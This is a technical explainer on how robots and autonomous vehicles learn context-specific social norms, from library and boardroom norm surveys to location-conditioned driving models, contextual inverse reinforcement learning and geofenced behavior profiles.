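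The width in the example fell from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 because, with fixed weights, each clear answer multiplies it by p₁, whether the answer is yes or no. Ten people who all agree leave the same width, about 0.11, as ten who split five to five. The width measures only the amount of evidence, so disagreement affects only the center.

For 14 actions, the list in step 2 has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, and each added action doubles that number. The full list can capture correlations between verdicts, such as that someone who forbids talking will normally forbid yelling too. Updating each norm separately, as in the example, takes only two numbers per norm but ignores these correlations.

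### What people list and what they accept

The data came from two experiments with pictures of eight everyday scenes. In the first, 100 people each saw four pictures and typed what one is allowed to do there, not allowed to do, or supposed to do. In the second, 360 people judged 14 actions for each picture. Seven were the actions listed most often for that scene, and seven came from the lists for other scenes. Malle, Bello and Scheutz report that 95% of norms were unique to one scene. Sarathy and colleagues give the same figure, but only for the top seven prescriptions (things one is supposed to do), and report 84% for permissions.

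These figures seem to support a separate set of norms for each setting, but later results weaken that argument, particularly for prohibitions. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) analyzed the ten most common answers for each scene from 119 people. They found that 87.5% of prescriptions and 82.5% of permissions were unique to one scene, but only 48.8% of prohibitions were. Separate sets would therefore duplicate many prohibitions.

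People also accept many actions they would not think to list. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, report that participants accepted 97.2% of the permitted actions from a scene's own list, but also 66.1% of those from other scenes' lists. The acceptance rate for actions from other scenes' lists was 43% for the library and 75% for the jogging path. An action's absence from a setting's list is therefore only weak evidence that it is unacceptable there, and a robot that treated its list as complete would refuse many harmless requests.

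The choice of scenes probably raised the 95% figure too. The researchers selected the scenes, which included a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a public restroom, partly because they were distinct. Eight kinds of restaurant would presumably share many more norms.

Participants recognized a scene's own prescriptions in 1,087 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,330 for those from other scenes. Prohibitions took longer, and participants were no faster with the scene's own (1,522 milliseconds) than with those from other scenes (1,374). Malle, Austerweil and colleagues infer that seeing a place brings to mind what to do there, whereas people retrieve a prohibition only when they consider the action. A robot could likewise load a short list of prescriptions when it enters a room and check prohibitions only for the action it is planning.

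### A library, a boardroom and the doorway between them

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on six permissions for a library and six for a boardroom. Four of the actions were the same in both places. Two simulated agents moved from the library into the boardroom and received survey answers as if they were observations. One agent always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure near the doorway, so it counted the observations it made there toward both rooms, to different degrees. Some of the results were:

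| Permission | Share of people who said yes | Agent sure of its setting | Agent unsure near the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking, library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking, library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

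For all ten permissions with data, the sure agent's interval contained the share of people who had said yes. The intervals were all 0.36 to 0.38 wide, even though people agreed completely about some actions and were divided about others. This fits the point that an interval's width does not reflect disagreement.

The center can be a poor estimate while the interval is still wide. Everybody accepted reading in the library, but the sure agent's interval was [0.63, 1], with a center of about 0.82. Dividing the lower end by 1 minus the width works better, because it gives the weighted share of yes answers. The result is 0.63/0.63 = 1 for reading and 0.27/0.63 = 0.43 for talking, close to the survey's 0.42.

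The unsure agent's result for talking in the library is more worrying. Its interval was only 0.21 wide, compared with 0.37 for the sure agent, and lay entirely above the true share. The doorway observations had given the unsure agent more evidence, but some of it belonged to the boardroom. The agent also formed an estimate for drinking in the library without any library data on drinking. Sarathy and colleagues had predicted the narrower interval, but they had also expected an agent unsure of its setting to be less certain about the norms. A robot that used the interval's width to decide when to ask for help would ask too rarely here.

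One repair would be to make doubtful observations less informative. If the robot is only 50% sure it is in the library, it could record a "yes" as [0.5, 1] instead of [1, 1], so the first update would give [0.1, 1] instead of [0.2, 1]. It could also set such observations aside until it knows which room they came from.

The test shows that the update rule can keep the norms of two settings separate if the agent knows where it is. It is weaker evidence about learning from observation, because the records were people's opinions about what is permitted, which are easier to interpret than the behavior of library visitors would be.

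### A robot that asks about each room

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, added scene recognition and implemented the approach on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it to ten places on the Penn State campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper turned its head to record video at each place. A neural network already trained on pictures of places then converted the images into lists of numbers called feature vectors.

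Pepper grouped similar vectors and stored the average and spread of each group, then discarded the images. When it learned a new kind of room, it generated artificial examples of the old kinds from these values and trained its classifier on the old and new examples together. Without this step, a network that learns one category after another tends to forget the earlier ones. The distance from a new image to the stored averages indicated whether Pepper had seen this kind of room before.

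Pepper was right at four of the five places in a new category and four of the five in a known one. With so few places, eight correct out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The experimenter typed in the correct label each time before Pepper stored any norms, so a recognition error could not put norms in the wrong set.

Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it could do things such as talk quietly, listen or walk around. The first answer set the interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0], which amounts to complete certainty. Under the 2017 rule with the weights used above, one "yes" gives only [0.2, 1]. When the experimenter said that quiet talking was forbidden in one library but allowed in the next, Pepper's interval widened from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. In this version, a wide interval can mean that people disagree or that evidence is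 scarce.

The learned norms show how unsafe the initial certainty was. Ten places with three questions each allow at most 30 answers. Pepper learned 24 norms, and six of them had intervals that reflected two conflicting answers, which accounts for all 30. So every time Pepper asked about the same action in a second room of the same kind, it got the opposite answer. Perhaps the rooms really had different norms, and "library" and "office" were too broad as settings, or perhaps the answers were unreliable. One experimenter gave all the answers, based on earlier norm studies, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Ayub and Wagner also did not use the norms to choose actions, leaving that for later work.

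### Places inside other places

A lookup works badly when one setting contains another. Sarathy and colleagues mention a learner who sees a group talking at a library's checkout desk and concludes that talking is permitted in libraries. Suppose a robot sees 60 people in the reading room, 6 of them talking, and 40 at the desk, all talking. A single entry for the library would record that 46% of people talk, which is wrong for both places, just as the pooled model of right turns on red was wrong for both cities.

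Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, suggest defining variants of a setting by adding conditions. Their imagined robot nursing assistant starts with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room. It later learns to answer if the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it delivers medication. But ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 variants of the same room, so a robot cannot learn a full set of norms for each. Storing a general norm and its exceptions is more practical.

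*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) takes this approach with norms that people state in words. It uses definite logical rules, whereas *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) used Dempster-Shafer intervals to learn norms from plain sentences. Each norm in the 2026 system has a list of conditions and applies when the situation meets all of them. A later permission creates an exception to an earlier ban on the same or a broader kind of action. If a librarian says "no talking in the library" and then "you may talk at the checkout desk", these rules allow talking only at the desk, as intended.

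If the librarian instead mentions the desk exception first and then bans talking in the library, the ban cancels the exception, although the librarian presumably still means it. This happens because priority depends on how broad the actions are and which statement came last, but not on how broad the places are. For nested places, designers would need to add a rule that the more specific place takes priority, much as a sign at one intersection overrides a city's default for turning on red.

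Olson and colleagues tested their rules in SocialBot, a program that tells users about each other's preferences only where the person who holds the preference permits it. It answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues. These covered every combination of conflicting statements in the test's design, but only one action, sharing preferences, and only one person's wishes at a time. The perfect score mostly confirms that the program applies its rules correctly, and is only weak evidence that the rules match what people mean in less orderly conversations.

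### Mistaking one setting for another

When a lookup system misidentifies a setting, it retrieves a whole set of wrong norms. A robot that mistook the library for the boardroom would raise its estimate for talking from 0.42 to 1 and lower its estimate for walking from 0.91 to 0.32, so it would talk freely and hesitate to move. Confusing two similar offices would do much less harm, so designers should weight recognition errors by how much the norms differ.

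The simplest remedy is to have a person confirm the setting, as Pepper's experimenter did. Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose that human teachers correct the robot's identification of its setting separately from its norms. Otherwise, a robot that has mistaken another room for a boardroom, and is told only "don't talk here", would learn the wrong norm for boardrooms. However, a person has to notice the mistake, or the robot has to detect its own uncertainty.

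A robot that is unsure of its setting could also consider several settings together. If it is 80% sure that it is in the library and 20% sure that it is in the boardroom, the weighted average acceptability of talking is 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.54. A more cautious robot would do only what most people accept in both places. This rules out talking, which most people don't accept in the library, and walking, which most don't accept in the boardroom, but allows reading and listening. Such caution seems sensible for a few seconds in a doorway, but a robot that was often unsure would be able to do too little to be of much use.

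Single features could also activate norms without the model identifying the setting. This is one of the two accounts that psychologists have proposed for people. A misread feature would then add one wrong norm instead of a whole set. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark of 550 scenarios for robots and other embodied agents, tests something close to this. The instructions leave out the relevant norm, and the agent has to infer it from evidence in the scene, such as a marked route to follow.

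Malle and colleagues also suggest that a robot could use its guesses about norms and settings to check each other. A few objects might activate norms that mostly occur together in libraries, which would make a library more likely and help the robot select what to look for next. This reasoning could become circular, though. The robot might classify a library as a café because a group there is noisy, and then treat the noise as acceptable.

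Limiting where the robot works may be more practical for now. Malle and colleagues give the examples of a nursing home and a cafeteria, where designers can list the few settings that occur and the signs that identify each one. In a familiar building, the robot can often get its room directly from a map.

Designers can also supply the norms along with the place. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, gives the robot's model the house's rules as text at the start, so the model does not have to work out which kind of household it is in. A model could behave well just because the rules match common custom, so the benchmark also includes 11 episodes with reversed rules. These check whether models that passed under the original rules still follow the rules they are given.

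### Starting again in every new setting

Separate sets of norms, like separate models for each city, share no data. With a weight of 0.8 on past belief, it takes 11 clear answers to narrow an interval to less than 0.1. A robot that, like Pepper, has six possible actions and asks three questions per visit would need 22 visits to each kind of room to do this for all six. Even after 22 visits to libraries, it would still start at [0, 1] for every action in a bookstore.

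Part of the remedy is a default for actions that the robot has no evidence about. Olson and colleagues distinguish between assuming that an unmentioned action is forbidden, which suits sharing personal information, and assuming that it is allowed, which suits walking or sitting. Pepper never asked whether it could walk in a library, for instance, but the second default would let it do so. People accepted two thirds of the actions listed for other scenes, which supports the second default for harmless behavior.

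Designers can also store a norm once when several settings share it. About half of the prohibitions in the picture experiment came up in more than one scene, so a shared list of prohibitions, with exceptions for particular settings, would make many questions unnecessary. Price's clusters of settings suggest that designers could also base their first estimates for a bookstore on those for libraries, using statistical methods to set how much weight the library estimates get. A neural model that takes the setting as an input can learn such similarities from data, but designers can no longer read its norms from a list.

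## Feeding location and setting into a learned policy or cost function

How well a shared neural model uses context depends partly on where the context enters the network. Designers have four main options, which they can combine.

### Where the context enters the network

A driving network first turns the camera image into features, which are numbers that measure how strongly certain patterns appear. The simplest option is to append the context to these features. If x is the list of features and z is the context, the next layer computes

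Ax + Bz + b

where A, B and b are learned. Engineers usually code a city as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that city's position. Bz then picks out one column of B, so each city adds its own fixed amount to every unit in the layer. This is cheap, since eleven cities and a layer of 512 units need only 5,632 extra numbers. But a fixed shift is much like a setting that raises or lowers the ratings of all behaviors together. Later layers can turn the shifts into combinations of context and action, but training has to discover these, and with hundreds of image features available it may hardly use the city at all. Appending suits small differences between contexts that all have plenty of data.

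The second option is to rescale the features:

x′ₖ = gₖ(z) · xₖ

Here gₖ(z) is a learned factor for feature k in context z. Suppose a feature responds to a red light when the car is due to turn right. The network can keep this feature at full strength in New York and weaken it in San Francisco. Rescaling therefore builds in an interaction between context and situation, which suits norms that require different actions in response to the same sight in different places. However, it only works on features the network already computes, so it can't add a missing feature for a local road sign.

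Designers can also train several sub-networks, called experts, and let the context decide how much each contributes:

output = Σₕ αₕ(z) · fₕ(x)

A mixture of experts suits contexts that fall into a few types. Each expert adds parameters, and the result depends on getting the mixing weights αₕ right. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) describes a planner that mixes two experts according to the navigation command, such as a left turn. On turns, one expert had 7 collisions at the three-second mark and the other had 24. The mixture had a lower path error than either expert alone.

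The last option is a separate output branch for each context on top of shared image features. The context determines which branch is used, so it cannot be left out of the computation. Many driving models already have one branch per navigation command. However, each branch is trained only on records from its own context. In a data set of 245,000 records where left turns make up 8%, a left-turn branch for each of eleven cities would get about 1,800 records on average, and far fewer in the smallest cities. Separate branches are worthwhile when there are few contexts, their rules differ sharply and each has a lot of data, as with left-hand and right-hand traffic.

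### How AnyD uses the city

*Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combines rescaling, mixing and branching in a model called AnyD. Its image network is small by current standards, but the tests add one part at a time, so one can estimate how much location contributes. The paper's motivating examples include right turns on red and the "Pittsburgh left", where the first driver waiting to turn left customarily goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

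The model works as follows:

1. An image network turns the front camera picture into 512 channels. Each channel records where one kind of pattern appears in the picture.
2. The model looks up the region embedding, a list of 512 learned numbers for the current city.
3. An attention module compares the region embedding with a summary of the image. The module has three parts, called heads, and each head produces a weight for every channel and one weight for itself.
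4. The model adds up the three heads' channel weights, counting each head by its own weight, and multiplies the channels by the result.
5. A planner takes the rescaled channels and the car's speed, and predicts five points on the path over the next 2.5 seconds. It does this once for each command (left, forward or right), and the current command selects the path.

Suppose the three heads give a channel for red lights the weights 2, 1 and 0. If the head weights in one city are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model multiplies the channel by 1.3. In another city, where the head weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it multiplies the channel by 0.4.

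Most of the training signal is the distance between the predicted points and those the human driver reached. Zhu and colleagues add two contrastive losses, which train a model to make some outputs similar and others different. The first compares the paths for different commands:

L = −log [ exp(−d₊/τ) / Σ꜀ exp(−d꜀/τ) ]

Here d꜀ is the distance between the path predicted for command c and the path the human drove, d₊ is that distance for the command the driver was following, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the two. With τ = 1, the loss is 0.15 if the correct branch is 0.5 meters off and the other two are 3 meters off, and 1.10 if all three are 0.5 meters off. A left-turn record also trains the forward and right-turn branches by pushing them away from the left turn, which is useful because the data contain ten times as many forward records as left turns. At a red light, however,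 the correct path for all three commands may be to stay still, and the loss then pushes two of the branches away from that path. This probably does little harm, because this loss has a weight of only 0.001 in the total.

The second contrastive loss has a similar form but applies to the weights of the three heads. It makes these weights similar for records from the same city and different for records from different cities. This is questionable for norms, because it pushes the weights for San Francisco and Washington apart even though Zhu and colleagues expect a model of turning in one city to work fairly well in the other. They gave this loss an even smaller weight, 0.0001.

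### How much of the gain comes from location

The data come from three public collections (Argoverse 2, nuScenes and Waymo) and cover ten American cities and Singapore. The main measure is average displacement error, the mean distance in meters between the predicted and driven paths.

| Model | Average displacement error |
|---|---|
| BEV Planner, an earlier model without location | 1.24 |
| AnyD's planner without location | 1.16 |
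| City appended to the features | 1.14 |
| Attention module | 1.09 |
| Attention module and command loss | 1.07 |
| Attention module and city loss | 1.06 |
| Full AnyD | 1.05 |

The full model improves on BEV Planner by 0.19 meters, but 0.08 of this comes from using a simpler planner, a change unrelated to location. About 0.10 of the remaining 0.11 is due to location, a reduction of about 9%, since the model already reaches 1.06 meters with the attention module and city loss but without the command loss. Zhu and colleagues give no error ranges, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

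Appending the city reduced the error by only 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the attention module under the same basic loss. However, applying attention to the combined image and city features instead gave an error of 1.20, worse than leaving location out. An adapter method that other researchers developed for recognizing images of different kinds reached 1.10, almost as good as the attention module. These results favor letting the context rescale features, but they are weak evidence for AnyD's particular design.

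AnyD's reported error at the final point of the path is 1.93 meters, compared with 2.17 for its location-free planner. Zhu and colleagues describe the overall figure as an average over cities, but averaging the results for the eleven cities gives 2.09 for AnyD and 2.22 for the location-free planner. The improvement on this measure may therefore be about half as large as reported.

The differences between cities also suggest that much of the gain has little to do with traffic rules. AnyD has a lower average error than its location-free version in every city, but the gap is 0.22 meters in Austin, 0.07 in Singapore and 0.01 in Mountain View. The gap is smaller in Singapore than in Austin even though Singapore is the only city where people drive on the left, perhaps because camera images already show which side the traffic is on. TCP, another model without location, has a lower average error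 than AnyD in Singapore (1.01 against 1.03), Austin (1.14 against 1.16) and Pittsburgh (1.09 against 1.12), whose local custom was one of the reasons for building AnyD. In Mountain View, AnyD also has a higher error at the final point than its location-free version (2.80 against 2.69).

The region embedding may have learned more than local driving rules. Each city comes from only one of the three collections, so its label also identifies the type of car and camera. Scenery differs between cities too, and Zhu and colleagues attribute Miami's unusual pattern of head weights to its tropical surroundings. Some evidence suggests that the embedding affects where the model looks for traffic. Given the same image, the model attended more to the middle and right with Boston's embedding, and more to the left with Singapore's. But no test measured whether AnyD waits at a red light in a city that bans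 turning on red. Its error on right turns fell from 1.43 to 1.19, which could reflect local rules, wider turns or better steering. Its average error at stop signs rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues divided each city into three areas by clustering GPS traces. The clusters separated Miami's beach from its downtown, and Washington's highways from its center. The error fell from 1.60 to 1.11 in Miami and from 1.27 to 1.09 in Washington. These errors are all higher than the main model's, so they are comparable only with each other. Much of the improvement could come from differences in speed between the areas, which posted speed limits would capture directly.

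### Simulation, unlabeled video and local training

Zhu and colleagues also tested AnyD in the CARLA simulator, which shows what happens after a model makes a mistake. Recorded drives can't show this because the recording continues as the human drove. They changed one simulated town to left-hand traffic and gave another more aggressive drivers and pedestrians. The driving score, which combines route completion with a penalty for infractions, rose from 0.36 with BEV Planner to 0.50 with AnyD. Because this comparison does not use AnyD's location-free version, some of the improvement may come from the simpler planner. The simulator test is still better evidence than the recorded drives that AnyD can handle towns with different rules, though Zhu and colleagues describe the overall success rates as quite low.

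AnyD was also trained on ten hours of YouTube driving videos that had a city label but no record of the car's path. Three trained models predicted the path, and only predictions on which they agreed went into the training data. This reduced AnyD's average error from 1.05 to 0.97. SelfD, an earlier method, reached 1.02 with unlabeled video and no location, so the model with location had a smaller advantage here. The approach can also pass on mistakes about norms. If the first models turn on red in New York, they will label New York videos with that turn, and the next model will learn the same mistake.

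In the federated version, each city trains its own copy of the model and sends the updated parameters to a central server, which combines them. The raw recordings and the region embedding stay local. The average error was 0.98, compared with 1.05 from training on all the data in one place and 1.19 from the same federated method without location. This is encouraging for companies that cannot pool their data. But the result depended on how the updates were combined, and a simpler method gave an error of 1.20. Error also rose in some cities. In Austin it went from 1.16 to 1.50, while in Phoenix it fell from 0.98 to 0.62.

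### Location in newer driving models

Models from 2025 and 2026 use location in other ways. *PriorEye* (2026) adds a store of street-level image features to planners that receive sensor data, the vehicle's own state and a navigation command. It uses location to retrieve the features along the planned route, which gives the car information about the road ahead. *RoCA* (2025) moves a model from one city to another and reports better results than its baseline even without further training in the new city. Both address what the car detects and how it drives in a given place, but neither provides a way to tell the model that an action is acceptable in one city and forbidden in another.

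In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison with AnyD's mixing. They trained a shared planner with a small add-on network for each of four areas, then tested it on three new maps in Japan, measuring how far the planned path strayed sideways from the line of the starting lane. The add-on from the nearest training area gave an average deviation of 13.7 meters, while mixing the add-ons according to distance gave 15.9 meters. None of eight schemes for choosing an add-on scene by scene did better than the nearest add-on, and even a perfect choice would have reduced the deviation by only 0.9 meters. In two further areas, the nearest add-on was not the best, so distance is a poor guide to which area's driving habits apply.

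Training on 20 scenes from one of the new maps helped far more, reducing the average from 12.4 to 6.9 meters on separate scenes. But the measure counts a correct turn as straying and gives good scores to a car that barely moves. The scenes also contained no other road users, so they could not test courtesy or right of way. In a simulator that responds to the car's actions, related models trained across several cities drove worse than the original planner. The study casts doubt on whether choosing among existing experts is enough in a new place, but it does not establish that the retrained planner drives well.

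A model can learn to use location from its sensor input even without a location label. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined NAVSIM, a driving benchmark in which 89.6% of the test scenes are within 4 meters of a training scene. The study retrained three camera-based or sensor-based planners with a split that kept training and test areas apart, and compared both versions on scenes neither had trained on. The planners trained on the original split scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher out of 100, and nearly all of this advantage came from places that a training drive had passed. Some also predicted parts of the road that no camera could see. Removing Pittsburgh from the training data lowered two planners' scores by about 11 points there and by less than one point in the other cities.

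These planners had memorized road layouts, and the study did not test norms. But a pooled model with a camera could plausibly memorize that cars wait at a particular New York intersection, without learning that the same rule applies on the next street. A city label could help because it also applies to streets the model has never seen. Poh and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the standard splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two of AnyD's three sources, overlap by about 85% and 54%. Zhu and colleagues made their own split, but if it overlaps as much, AnyD's errors on new streets are probably higher than reported.

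### Learning a cost that depends on context

AnyD produces a path directly, so a designer cannot look up what penalty it gives to turning on red in New York. A cost function is easier to inspect, and a planner can combine it with a new destination. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, show how to learn one that varies with context. They write it as a reward, so a cost is a negative number:

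r(s, z) = Σₖ wₖ(z) · φₖ(s),  where wₖ(z) = Σⱼ zⱼ Wⱼₖ

Here φₖ(s) is a feature of the situation, such as the minutes the car has waited. W is a table with one row per context variable and one column per feature. The context sets how much each feature matters, much as it rescales image features in AnyD. To learn W, the method takes these steps:

1. Start with a guess for W.
2. For each context, compute the policy that collects the most reward under the current weights.
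3. Add up the features this policy would produce, and subtract the totals for the human experts.
4. Adjust W so that the experts' totals score better by comparison.
5. Repeat until no policy scores better than the experts in any context.

The method minimizes the average over contexts of w(z) · (μ_planner − μ_expert), where each μ is a list of feature totals. This loss is never negative, and it is zero when the experts' behavior is optimal under the learned reward.

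In a right-turn-on-red example with two features, minutes waited and turns on red, the weights for San Francisco and New York both start at −1 per minute and 0 per turn. With these weights, the planner turns on red in both cities. San Francisco drivers do too, so that city's weights don't change. New York drivers wait half a minute and do not turn, so the planner's totals differ from theirs by −0.5 minutes and +1 turn, and the loss is 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the New York weights become −0.75 per minute and −0.5 per turn. Waiting now scores −0.375 and turning scores −0.5, so the planner waits, the loss falls to zero and learning stops.

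The method needs a model of how actions change the situation, and it must solve a planning problem for every context at every step, which is much more work than copying actions. Belogolovsky and colleagues tested it on toy problems and on a simulation built from records of sepsis patients, with fixed facts about each patient as the context. It worked in contexts absent from training, where copying the experts' actions did poorly. A designer who codes each city as its own row will not get this benefit, because a new city's row has no training data. A variable for the default rule on red would carry over to the new city.

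All of this assumes that somebody has labeled the context. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) considers an agent that knows how its priorities differ between contexts but not which context it is in. Each context has a strict ranking of the agent's objectives, so a lower one counts only where the higher ones leave a choice. The agent uses a few expert demonstrations and Bayes' rule to infer the context of each state. For example, a delivery robot might know one ranking for wards and another for loading bays, and infer which applies in a corridor from how staff move there. It could not learn a new ranking this way, because the method learns only which context each state belongs to.

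### Reading constraints from variation

Robot arms offer a different way to infer what matters in each context. Mronga and Kirchner (2020), in *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation*, guided a two-armed robot through tasks by hand, ten times in each context. The context variables included the width of the object, which arms the robot should use and whether it may tilt the object. A mixture model, which represents the data as a weighted sum of bell curves, learned how these variables go together with the robot's positions and movements. Given a context, it predicts the movement and a priority for each direction:

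priorityⱼ = 1 − (variance in direction j / largest variance in any direction)

The idea is that people repeat what is important and vary what is not. When someone polishes a table, the hand stays at the height of the surface but moves freely across it. If the variance is 1 vertically and 100 horizontally, the vertical direction gets a priority of 0.99 and the horizontal direction 0. Where tilting is allowed, the demonstrations should vary more in angle, so the robot can change the angle for another purpose, such as avoiding an obstacle.

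After training on objects 30, 40 and 50 centimeters wide, the model reproduced the movement for widths of 35 and 45 centimeters. It also produced a counterclockwise turn with both arms, although all the counterclockwise turns in its training data used one arm. A test that varied the permission to tilt would come closest to testing a norm, but Mronga and Kirchner's carrying test kept this permission fixed and changed only the starting position.

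Low variation is ambiguous evidence for social norms. If every driver in a city keeps the same distance from the curb, they may be obeying a rule, or the lane may just be narrow. High variation is more informative, because it suggests that people have a choice, as with right turns on red in San Francisco.

### Separating a constraint from a preference

The New York example above has the same problem. The update added a penalty for turning, but it also reduced the penalty for waiting from 1 to 0.75, which implies that New Yorkers are more patient. The demonstrations fit both explanations, which is why most methods for inferring constraints take the reward as known. They then look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior the reward doesn't (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

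The ambiguity matters as soon as conditions change. The learned weights give the planner only a mild preference against a turn that the law bans. It waits at a short light, but at any light longer than 40 seconds the cost of waiting exceeds 0.5 and it turns illegally.

Comparing contexts can help if designers assume that drivers in both cities dislike waiting equally. They can then use a single weight for waiting and let only the penalty for turning depend on the city. San Francisco's records then show that drivers would rather turn than wait, so something else must be stopping drivers in New York. If the weight is 1 per minute, a New York driver who waits half a minute instead of turning shows that the penalty there is above 0.5, and one who waits two minutes shows that it is above 2. No number of such records can show that the penalty is unlimited, so a hard ban still has to come from the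 statute. The assumption of equal dislike could also be wrong, since people in one city may be in more of a hurry.

Nobody knows the exact constraints that real drivers follow, so learned constraints also can't be checked against the true ones. Liu, Luo and colleagues therefore trained artificial experts under constraints they chose themselves, then counted how often a learned policy broke those constraints. They also propose a method that learns a probability distribution for the degree to which each action is allowed, which serves much the same purpose as the intervals for library norms.

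Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, do not assume that the reward is known. They first learn a total reward from the demonstrations and then split it into two parts:

total reward = task reward + remainder

Designers choose which features the task reward may use. The method finds the task reward that explains as much of the behavior as those features can, and treats the rest as the constraint. In one test, a robot carried an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The task features were the positions of the tray and the goal, which can explain why the tray moves toward the goal but not why the robot keeps the object level. The method therefore treats the penalty for tilting as part of the constraint, which the robot can reuse with other objects and destinations. Across the simulated tasks,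 success rates in new scenarios were up to 72% higher than with the next best method.

For a vehicle, the task reward could cover progress toward the destination and have the same form in every city, and only the remainder would depend on z. The car could then take a new route and still follow the local constraints. But the remainder contains everything the task features don't explain, including comfort and habit as well as norms. If New York drivers brake harder than others, for instance, hard braking would become part of New York's constraint. Designers would have to compare the remainder with the law or with people's judgments before treating it as a norm.

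Jang and colleagues set the limit on the learned cost at the highest cost in the demonstrations, so that every demonstration counts as valid. This works when the demonstrators are reliable, but in a log of ordinary traffic, a single New York driver who turns illegally on red could raise the limit enough to permit the turn for the whole fleet. Designers could instead set a limit that 99% of the records satisfy, but this would rule out some rare, lawful behavior, such as crossing a solid line to pass a stopped truck. It would be safer to have a person review the highest-cost records and decide which ones are violations.

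## Setting up geofenced behavior profiles for vehicles

A vehicle with a learned planner or cost function still needs the limits that apply on a given street at a given hour. Engineers can write down many of these limits, such as a city's rule on right turns on red or the hours when a school speed limit applies. A behavior profile is a named set of driving limits and preferences for a place or time window. The vehicle loads the profile when it reaches a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. An engineer can read a profile and change one line of it, whereas AnyD stores local habits as numbers inside a network.

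### What a profile contains

An invented profile for a street with a school might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Oak Street, from 100 m before the school entrance to 100 m after it |
| Time window | While the school beacon flashes; if the beacon is out of order, 7:30–9:00 and 14:30–16:00 on school days |
| Speed cap | 6.7 m/s (15 mph) |
| Following gap | 3 seconds instead of 2 |
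| Yielding | Stop for people waiting at the curb as well as those in the crosswalk |
| Maneuvers | No lane changes, no right turns on red |
| Source and expiry | City ordinance; check again at the end of the school year |

The boundary is a stretch of road, because an area on the map would also include a highway on a bridge above the school. The gap to the car ahead is in seconds, because the distance a car needs grows with its speed. A three-second gap at 6.7 m/s is 20 meters, while a two-second gap at 13.4 m/s is 27 meters.

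The learned model can still propose the path, and the planner rejects any path that breaks the profile. The speed cap and banned maneuvers work well as hard constraints, but the following gap should probably be a soft one. If a truck merges in front and cuts the gap to one second, a hard constraint would make the car brake sharply, which could cause a rear-end collision.

### Where a vehicle may drive and how it drives

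Companies already use geofences to limit where their vehicles may drive. To offer commercial service in California, a manufacturer must identify the operational design domain and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it, under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulation *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The domain can also restrict the time of day, according to California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. It can restrict the type of road too. For example, heavy automated trucks may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between depots and similar sites.

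In the European Union, the design domain is part of type approval, in which a regulator certifies a vehicle design. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 includes weather limits in the domain and requires a minimum risk maneuver, such as a safe stop, when the vehicle reaches the edge of the domain. Snow can therefore end a trip, as a city limit does. The car can plan a route that avoids the city limit, but snow may arrive during the drive.

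A behavior profile applies inside the permitted area. The definition of the design domain covers roads, weather and hours, but not how long a gap to keep or when to yield. Loading the wrong profile is also harder to notice than an error about the area's boundary, because a car that wrongly detects that it has left the area stops, which somebody soon notices, while a car with the wrong profile keeps driving and nobody may find out until it breaks a local rule.

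Regulators can restrict both where a fleet drives and how it drives there. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the department may limit where, how fast and in what weather a fleet may drive when public safety requires it. Unlike an order to stay out of a district, an order to stay below 25 mph there is in effect a behavior profile.

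### Which source wins

Suppose the map gives a limit of 30 mph, a sign shows 25, the surrounding traffic is doing 35 and the rider has asked the car to hurry. The designers need to decide in advance which source the car follows. A reasonable order would be:

1. Emergency orders and directions from officials at the scene.
2. Signs, signals and temporary markings that the car detects.
3. Traffic law and limits stored with the map.
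4. Habits learned from local drivers.
5. The rider's preferences.

Each source can only narrow the set of actions that the sources above it allow. The car in the example therefore drives at 25 mph. Local habit could still affect how quickly it pulls away from a light, and the rider could ask for a longer gap.

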